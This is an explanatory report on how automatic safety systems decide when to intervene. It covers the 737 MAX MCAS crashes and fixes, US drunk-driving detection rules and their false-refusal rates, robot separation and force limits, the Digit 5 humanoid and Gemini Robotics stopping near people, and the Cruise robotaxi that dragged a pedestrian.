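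On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. It read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) describes in its final report how MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down twice. The pilots partly corrected the trim and then used the cut-out switches.

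The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so the crew could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew appear to have switched the electric motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

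Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report named repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that these commands were part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by reducing power and using electric trim correctly. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. Either way, the crew had to diagnose the problem and follow the right procedure in order, close to the ground, with false alerts sounding.

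### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop an unwanted MCAS command. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking column and conflicting alerts that the fault would also produce.

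The assessment assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. According to the House committee, a test pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator session took more than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing still rated the hazard as less than catastrophic in normal flight, a rating that allowed a system to rely on one sensor.

Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Boeing reasoned that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, so they did not need to know what was moving it. But a runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, while MCAS stopped and restarted. The KNKT concluded that the lack of information made it harder for crews to respond properly.

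Boeing underestimated C in the threshold formula, the harm done by a needless command. MCAS provided a modest benefit, since it corrected the feel of the controls in a rare situation. A needless command would also do only modest harm if pilots could always stop it within seconds, but if even a small fraction could not, the expected harm included the loss of an airliner, and one sensor's reading was far too little evidence to act on.

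### What changed on the 737 MAX

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, and explains the required changes in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

- **Two sensors.** MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it switches off for the rest of the flight.
- **One activation.** MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It resets only after the angle has returned to normal.
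- **Less authority.** It can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling on the column alone.
- **A second computer.** The two flight-control computers check each other's stabiliser commands and stop an erroneous one, whatever its cause.
- **A working alert.** Every aircraft now tells its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree.
- **Manuals and training.** Boeing revised the emergency checklists, and pilots must practise an MCAS malfunction in a simulator.
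- **Separated wiring.** Boeing moved some of the stabiliser's wires apart, so that a short circuit is less likely to move it. This problem came to light in the review and did not cause the accidents.

With only two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot always determine which sensor is right. Switching MCAS off is a reasonable fallback, because the only effect is that the aircraft handles less well near a stall. European regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data so that the computer could outvote a faulty sensor, and Boeing agreed to develop one.

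### Limits on an automatic system's authority

The table compares Auto GCAS with both versions of MCAS.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the accidents | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor agreement | Monitors check the data and block a recovery after a fault | One sensor, with no comparison | Two sensors must agree |
| Limit on each action | One recovery at 5 g | 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement | No more than the column can counter |
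| Repetition | Ends when the path is clear, and needs a new predicted crash to restart | Could repeat indefinitely | Once per high-angle event |
| Override | Pilot can interrupt it or turn it off | Thumb switches paused it, and cut-out switches also disabled electric trim | As before, but the column is also enough |
| Pilot knowledge | Training, display marks and a notice of each recovery | Not in the manual | Manual and simulator training |

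Auto GCAS has far more authority at any one moment than MCAS did, because it pulls up at 5 g while MCAS moved the stabiliser slowly. But Auto GCAS stops its recovery once the jet is safe, while the original MCAS could keep adding small movements until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up. Limiting each action therefore offers little protection unless the total is also limited.

A safe override also depends on what the pilot knows about it and which controls it leaves working. The Lion Air captain could stop each movement with his thumb switch, but he had no way of knowing that this would restart the system. The cut-out switches did stop the system, but they also disabled the easiest way to undo its movements. With Auto GCAS, even a brief override can turn a successful recovery into a crash. Unlike the Lion Air captain, though, fighter pilots learn about the system before they fly with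 it and can tell when a recovery is about to start.

Neither Auto GCAS nor MCAS uses machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states this for Auto GCAS, and MCAS also followed fixed rules. On both accident flights, MCAS applied those rules to a false reading. More capable software would not have corrected the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem in time.

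## Cars that detect an impaired driver

Automatic emergency braking responds to an obstacle in the last seconds before a crash. A car could also respond to its driver's condition, for example by refusing to start if the driver is drunk. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). That was about 30% of all road deaths. In 2024 there were 11,904 such deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

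In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology that detects impaired drivers in new passenger cars. NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule, and in February 2026 it knew of no car in production that could measure a driver's alcohol level without the driver's help. So there are no crash records to show how well the technology works, and most of the debate is about how often it would make mistakes.

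### What section 24220 requires

The order is section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Supporters call it the HALT Drunk Driving Act, after the Abbas family, five people whom a drunk driver killed in Kentucky in 2019. A car can comply in either of two ways, or by combining them:

- It monitors how the driver performs and identifies whether the driver "may be impaired".
- It detects whether the driver's BAC is at or above 0.08, the legal limit in most states.

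Both have to work "passively" and "accurately". NHTSA takes "passive" to mean that the system needs no direct action from the people in the car. This rules out blowing into a tube, but a sensor in the start button could qualify because the driver presses the button anyway.

A car that detects impairment must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". That could mean not starting, capping its speed or stopping. A warning light alone would probably not be enough.

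The wording about performance is much broader than the wording about alcohol, since people can drive badly for many reasons. In January 2024 NHTSA published an advance notice, an early request for comments, that covered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction but not drugs. NHTSA listed the difficulty of telling these states apart as one of the unsolved problems.

### Where the rule stands

NHTSA had to issue the final rule by 15 November 2024. The law allows up to three more years, until November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the general legal requirements for vehicle rules. NHTSA's February 2026 report gives no date for a proposal and says that its findings have not changed materially since December 2024. The motoring columnist Fix (2026) complains in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that there was still no proposal in late October. Social media posts about a compulsory "kill switch" in 2027 cars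 are therefore wrong, as Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* explains.

Part of the delay comes from testing. Carmakers must be able to know in advance whether a car will pass, so NHTSA needs a repeatable substitute for a drunk driver. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, and is exploring one for touch sensors. Testing a camera that looks for signs of drunkenness would require a standard imitation of a drunk person's face or driving, which is harder to build.

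Opponents in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop the rule. In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Thomas Massie of Kentucky to cut off its funding (The Federalist, *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate*, 2023). He tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost 268 to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In April and May 2026, two other Republicans, Roy (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026) and Burlison (2026), proposed repealing the section.

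Opponents had more success in June, though the law stayed in force. The House Appropriations Committee added an amendment to the 2027 transport spending bill that would deny money for the rule and provide only that the transport secretary "may study" the technology, according to the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026). The committee passed the bill by 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The full House had not voted on it as of 1 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9170* (2026). That day the House took up a stopgap bill that would extend the 2026 spending terms to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Those terms do not include Massie's ban, so funding for the rule in 2027 is still undecided.

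Carmakers may add the technology to earn better safety ratings before any rule requires it. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, planned to start awarding points in mid-2026 for detecting impairment. By 2030, IIHS will add features that address impaired driving to the criteria for its top award.

### Sensing alcohol and fatigue

NHTSA and a carmakers' group have been developing two alcohol sensors since 2008, in a programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). One analyses the driver's breath, and the other works by touch.

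**Breath.** A sensor near the driver draws in cabin air and shines infrared light through it. Alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb different wavelengths, so the sensor can measure both. Exhaled breath contains far more carbon dioxide than cabin air does, which makes it possible to estimate how much the breath has mixed with the air:

alcohol in breath = alcohol at the sensor × (CO₂ in undiluted breath / CO₂ from breath at the sensor)

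If exhaled breath contains 4% carbon dioxide and the air at the sensor contains 0.4%, the breath has been diluted tenfold, so the system multiplies the alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading by ten. The sensor must also distinguish the driver's breath from a drunk passenger's. Several states are testing DADSS sensors in government cars, but these versions are not yet passive because the driver has to breathe towards them.

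A touch sensor shines light into the skin of a finger and measures which wavelengths come back. Alcohol in the tissue changes the pattern slightly. One advantage is knowing whose alcohol was measured, as long as the driver is the one who touches the sensor and isn't wearing gloves.

An infrared camera on the dashboard tracks the driver's eyes, eyelids and head. Long blinks suggest drowsiness, and a gaze that moves too little or to the wrong places may suggest drowsiness, distraction or alcohol impairment. NHTSA found that most such systems on the market look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, and few look for alcohol impairment.

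A car can detect signs of impairment by measuring how much it drifts within its lane and how the driver corrects the drift. Many cars can do this without a new sensor, but only once they are moving. Ice, crosswinds and potholes can make a sober driver swerve too.

Breath and touch sensors measure alcohol, while cameras and driving behaviour reveal its effects. Measuring the effects could also catch a driver who is dangerously tired, but it provides weaker evidence that someone is over the drink-driving limit.

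### Accuracy near the legal limit

NHTSA says error rates around the legal limit are still "unacceptably high", but gives no measured rate for any device. It also knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9% accuracy, and no independent test has confirmed such a figure. Two reviews it published in 2024 found no product on sale that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively.

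Sensor error makes the limit difficult to enforce. Suppose a sensor's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 grams per decilitre. If the car refuses to start at a reading of 0.08 or higher, it will stop 16% of drivers whose true level is 0.07, which is legal, and let through 16% of those at 0.09. Raising the threshold to 0.10 cuts the false refusals at 0.07 to about 0.1%, but lets through 84% of drivers at 0.09.

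In this model, the car almost never refuses a driver who has drunk nothing, because zero is eight standard deviations below the limit. Most false refusals would affect people who have been drinking but are still under the legal limit. In practice, faults, a passenger's breath or alcohol from hand gel would also cause the car to refuse some completely sober drivers. A camera, by contrast, may mistake tiredness for drunkenness in someone who has had no alcohol.

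### False refusals across the country

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one in every 1,800 trips. Because impaired trips are so rare, even an accurate device can block more sober drivers than impaired ones.

The table assumes that every car has the technology, that it checks the driver once per trip, and that it catches every drunk driver. The last column uses an IIHS estimate, cited in MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year.

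| Sober trips refused | False refusals per day | False refusals per year | Share of refusals that are right | False refusals per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 million | 2.3 billion | 5% | 227,000 |
| 0.1% | 622,000 | 227 million | 36% | 22,700 |
| 0.01% | 62,000 | 23 million | 85% | 2,270 |

NHTSA gives a lower figure, saying that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including drunk drivers the system misses. The agency does not show its calculation, but 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million.

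If a car wrongly refuses to start on 1% of trips, someone who makes three trips a day will be refused about 11 times a year. At 0.1% it happens about once a year, and at 0.01% about once in nine years. Few people would put up with 11 false refusals a year, but one in nine years might be tolerable if the car usually started on a second attempt.

NHTSA values a prevented death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year is worth $141 billion. False refusals would cancel out that benefit if they cost an average of about $62 each at an error rate of 1%, $620 at 0.1% or $6,200 at 0.01%. Many would cause no more than a delay or a taxi fare. By this measure, an error rate of 1% is probably too high, but 0.1% could be worthwhile, even though nearly two-thirds of the refusals would be wrong.

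This calculation leaves out the injuries that the technology would prevent, and counting them would raise the break-even cost. But the estimate of lives saved is optimistic. Saving 10,000 lives would mean preventing about 84% of the deaths in 2024, so nearly every drunk driver would have to be in a car that detects them and that they cannot trick. The technology would also take many years to reach most cars on the road.

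A false refusal can be fatal. At an error rate of 0.1%, one additional death for every 22,700 false refusals would cancel out all the lives saved. False refusals seem unlikely to cause that many deaths on ordinary trips, but some trips are emergencies.

### Who bears the errors

Average error rates don't show whether some drivers are affected more than others. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every driver is refused once in 1,000 trips, or that one driver in 1,000 is refused every time. A second attempt helps in the first case, but not if the cause is something permanent about the driver.

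People with disabilities or medical conditions are the most likely to be wrongly judged impaired. A camera system could mistake a drooping eyelid for drowsiness, and involuntary eye movements or a tremor could be mistaken for drunkenness. Adapted steering controls may also produce unusual driving patterns. These risks are plausible but haven't been measured. NHTSA's report gives no error rates for different groups of drivers, though a standard could require carmakers to test for them. Many of these people also depend heavily on their cars, so being stranded would be harder on them than on the average driver.

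A system that looks for fatigue might also refuse shift workers and new parents more often. They could in fact be unfit to drive, but they may have no other way of getting home.

Someone who has had several drinks at home may need to drive away from a violent partner or a wildfire. If the car refuses to start, that person could die even though the sensor was correct. A more accurate sensor cannot solve this problem, but an emergency override could, perhaps one that allows a short drive at limited speed. However, any override would also help drunk drivers who just want to get home. Section 24220's definition of the technology does not mention an override, so NHTSA would have to decide whether the words "prevent or limit" allow one.

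### Refusing, slowing or warning

Preventing the car from starting is the safest way to stop a drunk driver, because a parked car is already safe. This requires strong evidence of impairment before the trip begins, which only a breath or touch sensor is likely to provide. It also can't stop a driver who becomes drowsy, or whose blood alcohol rises above the limit, after an hour on the road.

NHTSA says the choice gets harder once the car is moving. Stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. Limiting the speed lets the driver keep going and would make many crashes less severe, but a car doing 40 km/h on a motorway endangers everyone behind it. A car with enough automation might pull over by itself, but it would have to find a safe place and steer there. Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) reports that critics fear a car would cut out because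 its driver blinked or swerved on an icy road. A system that reduced speed gradually, and only after repeated signs of impairment, would be less likely to cut out for such reasons.

A mistaken warning does less harm than any other mistaken intervention, so the car can warn on much weaker evidence. Warnings work best on people who want to drive safely and haven't noticed that they are tired. Someone who has chosen to drive drunk has already ignored more obvious warnings, and alcohol impairs judgement. NHTSA is nevertheless studying dashboard signals for alcohol impairment. A sensible design might warn on a camera's evidence alone and refuse to start only when an alcohol sensor gives a clear reading well above the limit.

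### Court-ordered interlocks and European warnings

Two existing technologies avoid much of the difficulty, one by targeting fewer people and the other by intervening less.

An ignition interlock is a breathalyser connected to the car's starter, and the driver must blow into it before the car will start. Courts and state agencies require interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving, and NHTSA calls them proven for this group. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) counts more than 5.7 million blocked attempts. The number of drunk trips prevented is probably smaller, since one person may try several times in an evening.

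Convicted drivers who must use interlocks are more likely to be over the limit than drivers in general. If one start in 100 in this group involved a driver over the limit, and the device refused 0.1% of sober starts, about ten of every 11 refusals would be correct, compared with about one in three for the whole population. Unlike a passive sensor, an interlock also measures a deep, undiluted breath. Much of the objection about liberty doesn't apply, because these drivers lose the freedom to start the car at will only after a conviction.

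Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to *European Cars Now Must Track Drivers’ Eye Movements In Name Of Safety* (Kresak, 2026). Martin Krantz, who runs the eye-tracking company Smart Eye, told Kresak that a driver might be allowed to look at the speedometer for two seconds but could get a warning immediately for looking at a phone. The limits depend on the car's speed. The same EU regulation made drowsiness warnings compulsory in all new cars two years earlier. Neither system has to stop the car, so a false alarm doesn't prevent a journey, but it is irritating and drivers may learn to ignore the warnings.

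### Reliability, privacy and liberty

Safety groups and victims' families argue that the country knows how to prevent a large share of road deaths and is failing to do so. MADD says that 32 people die in drunk-driving crashes every day, and that the June vote broke a promise to victims and survivors. It also says the cost is small, at $150 to $200 per car at first for the DADSS breath sensor and as little as a few dollars for new software where a car already has a suitable camera.

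MADD replies to sceptics of the technology's reliability that it "already exists today". It points out that carmakers received the DADSS breath design in 2025, that the supplier Seeing Machines announced alcohol detection that September, and that Smart Eye's version will be in two Japanese models in 2028. NHTSA's answer is more convincing for now, because a design or a supplier's announcement does not show how often a product refuses sober drivers, and the case depends on that figure. But NHTSA has not decided what error rate it would accept, so suppliers have no target.

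Opponents who object on grounds of liberty often fear remote control. After the January vote, Representative Keith Self of Texas said the government would be able to "shut off your car whenever it wants", IBTimes UK reports. MADD correctly replies that the law authorises neither remote shutdown nor police access. The decision would be made in the car, using its own sensors. This does not fully answer the concern about due process that CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* describes, because a machine could still stop someone who has broken no law, with nobody to appeal to at the roadside. Supporters can reply that drunk driving is already illegal and endangers other people, so a car that refuses to start is easier to justify than one that overrules a choice affecting only the driver. That argument is strong when the car is right, but it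 does little for a sober driver stranded by mistake.

The privacy dispute is about what happens to the data. A camera that watches a driver's face on every trip could produce a record that insurers, police or divorce lawyers would want to see. MADD says the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or sell such data, and Streetsblog USA notes that these systems generally don't store the images they analyse. But this doesn't necessarily mean the law forbids storage, and carmakers already collect other data from their cars. European law is stricter and requires drowsiness and distraction systems to process the data within a closed loop, delete it immediately afterwards and never make it available to third parties. MADD has offered to work with members of Congress on stronger privacy protections, and NHTSA could ask for a rule like Europe's without waiting for the sensors to improve.

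## Robots that stop when a person comes near

A factory robot arm only has to detect that somebody is close, whereas a car that refuses drunk drivers has to judge the driver's condition. A needless stop usually delays production by only a few seconds, so stopping is the standard response, and the main problem is doing it in time. Walking robots can also fall over when they stop.

### Keeping people at a distance

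Most industrial robots have worked behind fences, with gates that cut the power when opened. A fence is simple and reliable, but it prevents a worker and a robot from sharing a job, such as fitting a part that the robot holds in place. Without a fence, the robot must either stop before anyone can touch it or move so gently that contact causes no injury. Engineers call the first method speed and separation monitoring and the second power and force limiting.

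ISO set out the details of both in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. These details are now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the finished installation. The installation needs its own rules because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can be dangerous with a blade.

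Robots often use a laser scanner near the floor to keep their distance from people. It sweeps an infrared beam across the area and times the reflections to measure how far away objects are. The scanner does not distinguish people from objects, so the robot also stops for a trolley or a dropped box. This fits the threshold formula, because a needless stop does little harm, while a person the scanner misses could lose a hand. The scanner is also easier to test, because engineers only have to show that it detects any object above a certain size.

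The robot must begin to react while the person is still far enough away:

separation distance = v × (r + s) + u × r + d + a

Here v is the person's speed, u is the robot's speed, r is the robot's reaction time, s is the time it takes to stop and d is its stopping distance. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, and the second is how far the robot travels while it reacts. The allowances, a, cover how far a person can reach past the sensor's detection zone and possible errors in the measured positions.

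Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes half a second to brake to a stop. If it slows at a constant rate, it travels 0.25 metres while braking. The table compares reaction times of 0.1 seconds and 1 second, and also includes a slower robot with the same brakes.

| Part of the distance | 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | 1 m/s, reacts in 1 s | 0.2 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s |
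|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.96 m | 2.40 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 1.00 m | 0.02 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.01 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Total** | **1.61 m** | **3.95 m** | **0.65 m** |

The longer a robot takes to detect a person, the more space it needs to stop in time. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the distance required. A delay of 0.9 seconds increases the radius of the circle around the robot from 1.61 metres to 3.95, and its area from about 8 square metres to about 49.

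The last column shows why many installations slow the robot in steps as a person approaches. A robot that has already slowed to 0.2 metres per second can keep working until the person is 65 centimetres away. Slowing in steps also reduces the time lost to needless stops. If people walk past a robot 200 times in a shift and each pass stops it for 10 seconds, the factory loses more than half an hour of work, which gives people a strong incentive to move the scanner or switch it off.

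The calculated distance of 1.61 metres is too short if the person is running or leaning over the scanner's beam. The calculation assumes a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second, and for a person running at 3 metres per second the distance would have to be about 2.45 metres. The allowance of 0.3 metres is also small for a scanner near the floor, because a person can lean over the beam with an outstretched arm. For that case, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place such sensors, required at least 0.85 metres for reach, which would raise the total to about 2.2 metres.

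A robot that stops to keep its distance may restart by itself once the person has moved away, whereas somebody has to reset it after an emergency stop. Automatic restarts make sense for stops that happen hundreds of times a day, but they are safe only if the sensor can detect anyone still in the area, including somebody crouching behind a pallet.

### Limiting the force of contact

Force limiting allows the robot to touch people. The arm measures the load on its joints and stops when it meets unexpected resistance. Designers also round its edges and pad its surfaces, since a narrow edge does more damage than a flat surface at the same force.

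ISO/TS 15066 lists a maximum force for each part of the body. If the robot presses someone against a fixed object, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest or fingers (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) and 65 newtons on the face. For a brief knock, the limit doubles on most of the body but not on the head. The figures draw on a study that measured how much pressure it took to cause pain in 100 healthy adults. A limit based on pain leaves a margin before injury, but data from healthy adults don't reliably show how much force a toddler or a frail 85-year-old can withstand.

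The force limit also determines how fast the arm may move. The specification treats the struck part of the body as a spring with stiffness k. At the maximum force F, the spring has absorbed F² / 2k of energy. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives the highest permissible speed:

speed = F / √(m × k)

where m combines the masses of the moving parts of the person and the robot:

m = (person × robot) / (person + robot)

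For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the moving part of the arm weighs 10 kilograms, the reduced mass of the arm and chest, m, is 8 kilograms. The limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons, so the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. A heavier arm would have to move more slowly, which is why robots that rely on this method are usually small.

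Force limiting depends much less on perception than keeping a distance does, because a joint sensor can register contact with a person even if the camera has mistaken them for a coat on a hook. But the robot responds only after it has touched someone, so the method doesn't work for a robot that carries a knife or a pan of hot oil.

### Robots that may fall when they stop

Cutting the power is the usual safe way to stop a machine. It works for a robot arm on a fixed base, because brakes hold the arm in place when the power goes off. But it can make a two-legged robot topple, because the robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. ISO calls this "actively controlled stability" in its draft standard for such robots.

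Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled on 15 September 2026, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases roughly 1,100 joules, whereas the chest limit above corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Only some of the fall's energy would go into the person underneath, but the gap is so large that force limits cannot make a falling humanoid safe.

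People therefore have to stay out of its reach. A robot of this height can hit someone 1.8 metres away as it falls, or about 2.2 metres away if its arms are raised to its maximum working height. Both distances are larger than the 1.61 metres in the first column of the table, and neither includes how far the person walks while the robot is falling. A humanoid that might fall needs either more space than a robot arm with the same reaction time or a way to stop without falling.

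Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if communication with the controller failed.

The next version carried its safety controller on board, a separate industrial computer that can step in when the main computer has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Losing communication now triggers this stop too. Agility still did not consider this enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

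The barriers take up space and keep robots away from many jobs. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with "10-by-20" plexiglass walls. If he means feet, each enclosure covers about 19 square metres. A robot that reacts in a tenth of a second needs less than half that area clear of people, but one that takes a second needs more than twice that area. Unlike an enclosure, the slower robot would need its space only some of the time, but it would hardly ever move in a busy aisle.

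### How Digit 5 responds to people

Digit 5 uses several types of sensor and AI software to look for people. When it detects someone, it can steer around them, stop or sit down, according to Agility's press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

Sitting or crouching lowers the robot's centre of mass, so a fall from that position releases less energy and reaches less far. A robot sitting firmly may not need power to stay balanced. However, lowering itself takes time and requires empty space below and behind it. Stopping on its feet is faster, but the robot then needs its motors to stay balanced. Walking around someone interrupts the work least but relies most on predicting where they will go.

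Digit 5 also has a separate safety controller, similar to the separate monitors on the fighter jets' Auto GCAS. 凤凰网 reports that when the robot detects a person within a dangerous range, the controller immediately starts a graded response. This protects people if the main computer plans a bad movement, but much less if the robot fails to see them, because the controller can respond only to people that the sensors and AI software have detected.

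A laser scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from objects because it stops the robot for everything. A humanoid can't work that way because it has to walk up to shelves and pick up boxes. It must tell people from objects, even as its own body turns and sways. Dust and reflections in a real factory can also disrupt its perception, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

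Sensors elsewhere in the building could cover some of the robot's blind spots. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership between Agility and FORT Robotics that would give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. The partnership also includes a pendant that lets a person stop the robot at once. Unlike a watch's countdown, which lets the owner cancel an intervention, the pendant lets a person add one that the robot's software failed to make. Pressing it needlessly loses the factory a little time.

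### Company claims and certification

Agility's design goal, which it calls "cooperative safety", is for the robot to share a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. Certification would require an independent body to examine the robot and confirm that it meets published standards.

NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit's human detection, says it and Agility will use its inspection lab to check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity "before final third-party certification". The standards for those checks include ISO 13849, the source of the performance levels in the first section. The inspection is useful preparation, but NVIDIA has a stake in the result as Agility's business partner. Neither Claims Journal nor 凤凰网 reports that Digit 5 has a certificate.

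According to Pearl, an earlier Digit apparently passed a safety inspection that the company described in November 2025 as "OSHA-recognized". OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, recognises private testing laboratories but does not approve robots itself, so the phrase describes the laboratory that carried out the inspection. The inspection also predates Digit 5's system for working without barriers.

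Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation in customers' facilities. Those hours are good evidence of whether the robots can do the work, but the robots were behind barriers, so they are weak evidence of how reliably Digit 5 will avoid people. The total is also small by the standards of machine safety. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required a robot's safety functions to meet performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one per 22,000 hours.

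Manufacturers normally demonstrate a performance level by analysing components and backup circuits, because counting failures would take millions of hours. That analysis works for a relay or a brake, but it would not reveal when an AI model misses a person who is in an unusual posture or wearing an orange vest, which can happen without any component failing. Agility, which recognises this problem, is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. It argues that companies should measure how well their models perform, detect when they fail and keep monitoring them after deployment.

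The company has a strong incentive to get the robot into factories soon. Its orders of more than $300 million depend on meeting product specifications and delivery dates, according to 凤凰网. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and commercial sales at the end of that year. Its safety claims may still be true, but buyers should ask for the robot's detection rate, reaction time and stopping distance. The announcements emphasise what the robot does after it detects a person, but the risk depends just as much on how often it fails to detect one.

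### Stopping with a general-purpose AI model

Google DeepMind has tested whether a general AI model can also keep robots away from people. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model interprets video, plans a task and passes each step to other software that moves the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume work only once the area is clear. The model also outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on a human proximity benchmark, which tests how well a model detects people around the robot.

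A model can outperform others and still not be reliable enough to protect someone. If it detected 99% of approaches and people walked up to the robot 50 times a day, it would miss one every two days on average. A needless halt usually does little harm, so the developer could lower the threshold for stopping, but that only helps if the model detects some sign of the person.

Speed is also a problem. Hansen and Xu promise response times of less than a second, but by the calculation above, a delay close to a second could require almost 4 metres of clear space. Developers reach the model through an online service, so a slow connection could add to the delay. In a separate test of finding key moments in videos, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average.

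Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version of this feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5. It explains that the models can detect people entering the robot's operating area and should then stop work, but that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but several together block most accidents. It also tells developers that they are responsible for using the models and any equipment safely. Hansen and Xu do not claim a safety rating for the newer model either.

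A sensible design would let such a model slow the robot early and leave the final stop to a simpler, faster system. A model that understands a scene could notice a worker walking towards a blind corner and slow the robot several seconds before a scanner would react. A false alarm would delay the robot a little, and the scanner could still stop the robot if the model missed the worker.

### When the robot misjudges what is safe

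After stopping, a machine may have to decide whether to stay where it is or move somewhere safer, and that decision also depends on perception. The clearest example involves a self-driving car.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again. She was seriously injured.

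According to the recall notice Cruise filed with NHTSA in November 2023, the software had misread the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over. That would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. Pulling over after a crash is usually a good rule because a car that stays in its lane can cause a second collision or block an ambulance.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

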